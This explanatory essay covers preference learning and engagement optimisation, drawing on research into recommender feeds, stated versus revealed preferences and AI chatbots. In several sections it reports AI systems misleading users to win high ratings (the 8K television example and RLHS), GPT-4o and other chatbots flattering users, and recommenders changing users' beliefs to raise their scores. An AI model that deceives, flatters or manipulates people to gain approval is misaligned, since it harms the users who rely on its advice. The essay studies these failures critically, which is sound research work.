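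Armstrong and Mindermann argue that scientists' usual preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the odd ones here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits has to generate all of the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The odd explanations add only a few lines to that program, such as "whatever she does is what she wants", so they are among the simplest available.

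Preferring the simplest explanation of Lena's behaviour can't even show whether she likes or dislikes being tired. Any sensible explanation has a counterpart in which all her wants are reversed and she pursues the opposite of what she wants. Both predict the same behaviour, and the program for the counterpart is only slightly longer.

These results assume that the programming language is "reasonable", since someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the odd ones. They point out that it would have to include many details about people's biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

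Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because answering a question is also behaviour. If Lena says she wants to sleep more, the system still has to assume that people usually know what they want and report it truthfully. This assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from her behaviour.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

People constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Evans and colleagues relied on such assumptions when they chose which biases to include and how likely each kind of person was.

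*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) considers two ways to narrow down the possible explanations for a person's choices. One is to assume that people are close to optimal, which rules out the possibility that a woman always chooses what she hates. The other is to start with tasks where the system knows the person's goal. If someone trying to catch trains keeps arriving ten minutes late, she probably underestimates how long journeys take, and the system can allow for this when it doesn't know her goal. But this works only if she makes the same mistake in both settings. Experienced payday borrowers predicted their borrowing well on average, while gym members greatly overestimated their visits, so a bias measured in one part of life may not apply to another.

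A third possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is betting very confidently, and she stays in. She may want to win money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect him to win because he seems confident. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to stay in. Researchers could tell which goal she had if they could see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner. To do that with a real person, they would need to know what her brain activity represented.

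Assuming that people are roughly competent and don't enjoy exhaustion rules out the strangest explanations of Lena's behavior, but it doesn't distinguish her from Maya or Tess. The designers also have to decide which of her choices to trust. One common answer is to trust the choices she makes in advance, when she has time to think.

### When more engagement means less value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, adopt this answer in a model of a platform whose owners sincerely want to make users happy, but can see only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the model counts only the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. (They call the two selves system 1 and system 2, but their model draws more on theories of present bias than on dual-process psychology.)

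A user looks at one item after another, such as videos or posts. The model has four quantities:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective self, while she still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else she could be doing in the time one item takes.
- q, the span, is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- p, the moreishness, is the chance that an item makes the impulsive self go straight on to the next one.

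A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self wants to be there, and gains v̄ − W from each item. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, she has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going, so she loses W on each item. This lasts for p/(1 − p) items on average. The expected session length T and expected value S are therefore

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

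If S would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

Two sessions of the same length can have very different values. Let W be 1 and v̄ be 3. If p is 0 and q is 0.8, the average session lasts five items and is worth 10. If p is 0.75 and q is 0.5, the average session also lasts five items, but the user wants only two of them and the session is worth 1.

Now suppose the platform's owners keep making the content more moreish without changing anything else, with q fixed at 0.5.

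| Moreishness (p) | Average session (items) | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she has quit) | 0 |

To the owners, every change seems like an improvement until the user suddenly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case, the content that keeps users longest has zero value to them.

Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad. If v̄ rises from 3 to 3 + p as p increases, the value of a session rises until p is about 0.29 and then falls. Session length keeps growing until p is about 0.85, by which point the value is again zero.

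Engagement can also be a poor guide to value when nobody is acting on impulse. Suppose p is 0 and someone wants to learn to fix a tap. One clear video with a value of 5 answers her question, so she stops after one item and the session is worth 4. A long series with a q of 0.8 and a value of 1.5 per video keeps her watching for five items, but that session is worth 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content isn't the most valuable, it must either be more moreish than the most valuable content, or have a longer span and less value per item.

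Maximising engagement works well if no content strongly tempts people to keep consuming it and all of it has about the same value. Learning from behaviour can help people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and others, who estimated that consumers gained substantially from personalised rankings compared with a standard list of bestsellers, although some gained more than others. But it notes that few studies of recommenders examine what users lose by following the recommendations.

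Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a platform to find out how moreish its content is. It could ask users how long they had wanted to stay. If they wanted two items and watched five, the three extra items imply a p of 0.75. It could also put breaks in the feed. A user who still wants more will carry on after a break, while one who was only watching on impulse will often leave. If turning on autoplay raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

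The model's main weakness is its assumption that people correctly predict how much a visit will be worth to them. In Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment on phone use, participants were partly unaware of their self-control problems. Suppose the true p is 0.85, so the average session is worth about −1.7, but a user believes p is 0.5. She expects a session to be worth 3 and keeps coming back. The owners would see longer sessions and no drop in the number of users, even though the average visit left her worse off.

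### When stated reasons and choices disagree

Most of the remedies above rely at some point on what people say. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, argue that designers should rely less on such statements. They asked 50 people who regularly handle email at work to imagine being a project manager at a technology company. Each participant saw 15 pairs of emails and chose which email in each pair they would rather have an AI help them answer, for a total of 750 comparisons. The 16 emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine.

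Effort predicted these choices best. It correlated at 0.60 with how strongly participants preferred help with each email, while urgency's correlation was about zero. Yet urgency came first when participants ranked the four features by importance at the end, a result Lai and colleagues call "a complete preference inversion".

That description is too strong. Participants ranked urgency and effort almost equally, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, where 1 is most important. The survey also listed urgency first and effort second, which may have influenced the ranking. The correlations come from only 16 emails, too few to rule out a moderate effect of urgency. An average of zero could also hide opposite preferences, if some people want help with urgent emails and others prefer to answer those themselves.

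The researchers also compared how well different sets of weights predicted the choices.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 55.2% |
| Weights based on participants' stated ranking | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 58.9% |
| Best machine-learning model | 60.5% |
| Weights based on participants' choices | 61.3% |

The behavioural weights beat the stated weights by 3.6 percentage points, or 27 of the 750 comparisons. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers chose the weights. They turned the stated ranking into weights of 40% for urgency, 30% for effort, 20% for the sender and 10% for the type of request, although participants had ranked urgency and effort nearly equal. They also derived and tested the behavioural weights on the same 750 comparisons, which gives those weights an advantage. The machine-learning model provides a fairer test,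 because the researchers tested it on comparisons they hadn't used to train it. It beat the stated weights by only 2.8 points.

Lai and colleagues also found that participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave straight after a choice, but that 66% of participants mentioned it when they looked back at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember and that urgency sounds more professional than avoiding effort. But participants gave about one reason after each choice and nearly three when looking back, so most reasons should have come up more often at the end. Someone who wanted help with an urgent email three times out of 15 could also accurately name urgency as one of her reasons.

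The email study suggests that people are imperfect judges of what affects their choices, as Nisbett and Wilson argued. But Morris and colleagues found much better self-knowledge when people chose between homes with the features listed in front of them. Participants in the email study had to work out from a short story how urgent each message was and how much effort it would take. They were also explaining choices they had just made, so the results don't show how well they could predict what help they would want next month.

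Lai and colleagues conclude that writing assistants should learn from which suggestions people accept, rather than from a settings page. This may be good advice for predicting when someone will accept help, but accurate predictions don't show that the help is good for them. For example, a system could correctly predict every night that Lena will open her video app without its designers learning that she would be better off asleep.

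## Should a system follow what people want now, what they predict or what they say later?

Suppose the designers of Lena's video app wanted to help her and could collect any information. They could go by whether she opens the app at eleven o'clock. They could ask her in the morning how much she expects to enjoy that night's videos, ask how she feels while watching, or ask the next day how the evening was. Or they could ask for her considered judgement, which is what she concludes when she has the relevant facts, time to think and no video in front of her.

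| Signal | What it would be for Lena | Errors it inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice now | She opens the app at eleven | Present bias, and the pull of her current mood or tiredness |
| Forecast | In the morning, she predicts how much she will enjoy watching | Too little allowance for a different state of mind, for whatever else happens that day and for her own lapses |
| Momentary rating | She rates her mood between videos | Leaves out tomorrow's tiredness and anything she values apart from mood |
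| Retrospective rating | The next day, she rates the whole evening | Too much weight on the most intense and last moments, and on excuses she has made since |
| Considered judgement | On Sunday, she looks at her records and decides how often she wants to watch | A flattering or outdated self-model, and too little weight on pleasures she can't feel at the time |

Because the errors differ, designers can learn from disagreements between signals. If Lena enjoys the videos while watching them but regrets the evening the next day, the problem is probably how late she watches, and better videos won't solve it.

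### Ranking a feed by what users say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how well Twitter (now X) serves its users when it ranks tweets by likely engagement, such as replies or time spent. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that this ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

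The engagement ranking showed people angrier tweets than the chronological feed did (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more politically hostile ones (by 0.24). When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, participants slightly favoured the engagement ranking overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 lower than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. So engagement seems to be a poor guide to which political tweets people say they want, but the study gives little reason to think it does worse than a chronological feed for other tweets.

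The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of their roughly 20. These tweets were less angry than those in the engagement feed and left readers happier. But participants had reported their emotions and preferences in the same survey, so the agreement between the two isn't surprising. Nobody used the third feed, so the study can't show whether people would have stayed happier with it.

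The third feed was also less hostile, but almost entirely because it showed readers fewer tweets from their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A feed that follows stated preferences may therefore show people less of what their opponents think. When Milli and colleagues used hostility to break ties between tweets that readers wanted equally, the feed became much less hostile without showing readers more from their own side.

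### Rating advice after acting on it

A person's stated preference can also be wrong because she doesn't yet know how things will turn out. Developers often train language models to give more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. People usually rate an answer before acting on it, so the rating is partly a forecast, and the answer itself can influence that forecast.

In an invented example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. A suitable one is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. The shop has no suitable ones. If an honest chatbot tells her this, she buys nothing and expects 0. If a chatbot exaggerates and leaves her 90% sure that one of them is suitable, she buys it and expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If she rates the conversation by what she expects, training will favour the exaggeration. If she rates it after any television she bought has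 arrived, the honest chatbot gets 0 and the exaggerating one gets −1.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared chatbots trained on ratings given straight after each conversation with chatbots trained on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome. Another language model played the shoppers and gave the ratings. Two hundred people then tried the finished chatbots in ten shopping tasks.

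| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people rated a chatbot that misled them about the same as one that helped them, but their later ratings of the two differed. This task suits later ratings unusually well, because buyers learned a simple fact about the product within minutes, before they could forget the advice or get used to the wrong television. Someone who rates a careers adviser five years later has had time to forget the advice and get used to the wrong career, and she never sees how the other career would have gone.

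### Flattering answers

OpenAI had trouble with immediate ratings in ChatGPT, which millions of people used. In late April 2025, it released an update that made its model GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Users in a small trial liked the new version, and OpenAI relied on that result even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

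OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so it isn't clear how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed.

Experiments support the idea that people rate flattery highly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other much less often. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the chatbot more and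 were more inclined to use it again. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that they also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality.

Nobody knows which of these 800 people really were in the wrong, and the researchers measured whether people intended to apologise but didn't check whether they did. Two other experiments partly avoid the first problem by having 1,605 people imagine being in a conflict in which an online crowd had judged them to be in the wrong. Flattery made them surer that they were right. In one experiment, it made no difference whether people thought a human or an AI had written the reply, so labelling answers as AI-written probably wouldn't protect users.

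Waiting for a later rating may not help much with flattery. The shopper finds out that her television lacks 8K resolution. But if a chatbot convinces a man that he was right to ignore his sister, and the siblings then stop speaking, he may blame her and think even more highly of the advice a month later.

### Four weeks with an AI companion

An early rating can also mislead because the pleasure wears off. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned one to each participant. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and tried to build a relationship with the user.

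After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points because ratings had fallen for the warm versions and risen for the cold ones. A company that relied on ratings from the first conversation would have overestimated the advantage of warmth almost threefold, but it would still have chosen the version that people found more engaging a month later. If the gap had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have closed after about 12 more conversations.

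People also became more attached to the chatbots. Compared with people who had a cold version, those with a warm version reported about six points more sadness when conversations ended, a difference that grew over the month, and they became more interested in having an AI companion in future. But the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health, loneliness or social connection.

This looks like wanting something more while liking it less, but the study measured wanting indirectly. The researchers scheduled the conversations, so people couldn't show how much they wanted to talk by talking more often. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. At the end of the study, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it, but people with warm versions were no more likely overall to do this than people with cold ones.

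Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That number isn't very informative by itself, because the researchers sorted people into four groups by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, and noise alone would put about a quarter of people in each group. The comparison between versions is better evidence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who had emotional conversations with a warm version instead of political conversations with a cold one.

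### When the system changes the person

If using a chatbot makes people want to use it more, the chatbot may have partly caused their later approval of it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with a man called Bob. Each day, a recommender system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he hates them and rates seeing them at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. If the system then leaves him alone, he goes back to his old views.

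Suppose leaving Bob alone counts as 0, and the designers add up his ratings as he gives them. If the system shows him conspiracy theories every day for H days, then

total = −100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

The total is positive for any period longer than two days, so converting him is the highest-scoring policy. The designers could change whose ratings count, but each alternative has its own problem.

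| Whose ratings count | Policy with the highest score | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Convert him, if the period is longer than two days | Rewards the system for changing him |
| Bob's at the end | Convert him, even if the period is a single day | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Bob's at the start | Leave him alone | If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one |
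| Those of every Bob he could become, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Can rule out helpful changes too |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that every rule either risks rewarding unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system may do nothing. One rule uses the preferences Bob would have developed without the system, which designers might estimate by randomly withholding it from some people. But a tutoring system built on that rule would not be rewarded for making a student care about history if she wouldn't have come to care about it without the tutoring.

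Most people would side with the original Bob, but the ratings don't explain why. Piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves could produce exactly the same sums. Many parents would approve of the lessons because they teach the child a skill, while the conspiracy theories mislead Bob about the world. To tell the two cases apart, designers have to look at both the ratings and how the system changed the person.

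Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to do this. They argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, and that designers should set limits on that influence. Their proposed system tries to improve a person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy several constraints. One of these limits the conflict between different layers of preference, such as a craving and a long-term commitment:

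D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

D is the amount of conflict at each step, γ (at most 1) can reduce the weight of later conflict, and ε is the maximum total conflict allowed. A second constraint, reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied the person would be with the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at the end.

Neither of these constraints would reliably protect Bob. As a convinced conspiracy theorist, he may feel no inner conflict, and he would endorse his own conversion. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation and keep people's beliefs grounded in evidence, which is more likely to protect him. But someone would have to decide what counts as manipulation and how much to allow, and a company that profits from Bob's attention has a reason to allow more.

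### Overruling people and letting them set limits

In another example, Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. If she is hungry and will regret the meal tomorrow, there is a good case for refusing, because she asked for this help when she was thinking clearly.

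The economist Robert Sugden objects to this kind of reasoning as paternalistic. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that economists who want to correct people's mistakes tend to assume everyone has an inner rational self with consistent preferences, an assumption that has little support in psychology. If there is no such self, a designer who calls Alice's first request her real preference and her second a mistake is making a value judgement on her behalf. Sugden would rather judge institutions by whether they give people opportunities to get what they want, even if those wants are inconsistent.

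This is a good objection to a designer who decides for Alice that her health matters more than her enjoyment of food. She may have learned that the diet wasn't helping, or decided she would rather eat what she likes. People's calmer judgements can also be wrong, as when Tess blocked an app she was right to enjoy.

The objection is weaker when designers have to choose something for the user anyway. A social media feed has to be in some order, and ranking it by clicks favours what people want on impulse over what they want on reflection. Respect for people's choices also doesn't justify misleading them. The shopper who bought the wrong television wanted an 8K one and believed she was getting it, so she never wanted the one she bought.

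Designers can avoid part of the dispute by letting Alice set her own limits, but they still have to decide when she can lift them. One option is a one-day delay, which blocks an impulse but allows a real change of mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a burger gives her 6 units of pleasure straight away and does 10 units of harm to her health later, and that she has a β of 0.5, so she halves the weight of anything in the future. Tonight the burger looks worth 6 − 5 = 1, so she wants it. But if she can only lift the limit from tomorrow, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so the burger looks worth 3 − 5 = −2 and she leaves the limit in place. If her health improves and the harm falls to 4, tomorrow's burger looks worth 3 − 2 = 1 and she lifts the limit.

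It would work less well if Alice decided while hungry, because hungry people tend to overestimate how much they will want food later. The assistant could ask her to confirm the change after a meal. She might also set a limit that she doesn't need, or one too weak to help, as people do with commitment contracts. But a mistake would do little harm if she can lift the limit after a day without paying a fine.

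*Large Language Lovers* (2026), a small study, describes users of AI companions who write instructions for how their companion should behave and revise them to keep the relationship stable. But one participant encouraged their companion to define its own identity and hesitated to control it. People who are very attached to a companion may have the most need to restrict it but be the least willing to do so.

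Several AI companies let users choose between a warm and a more professional tone. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that someone who chooses after one conversation will tend to overestimate how engaging she will find a warm chatbot in the long run. A company could ask her again after a month, when she would know better how much she enjoys talking to the chatbot but might also find it harder to give up.
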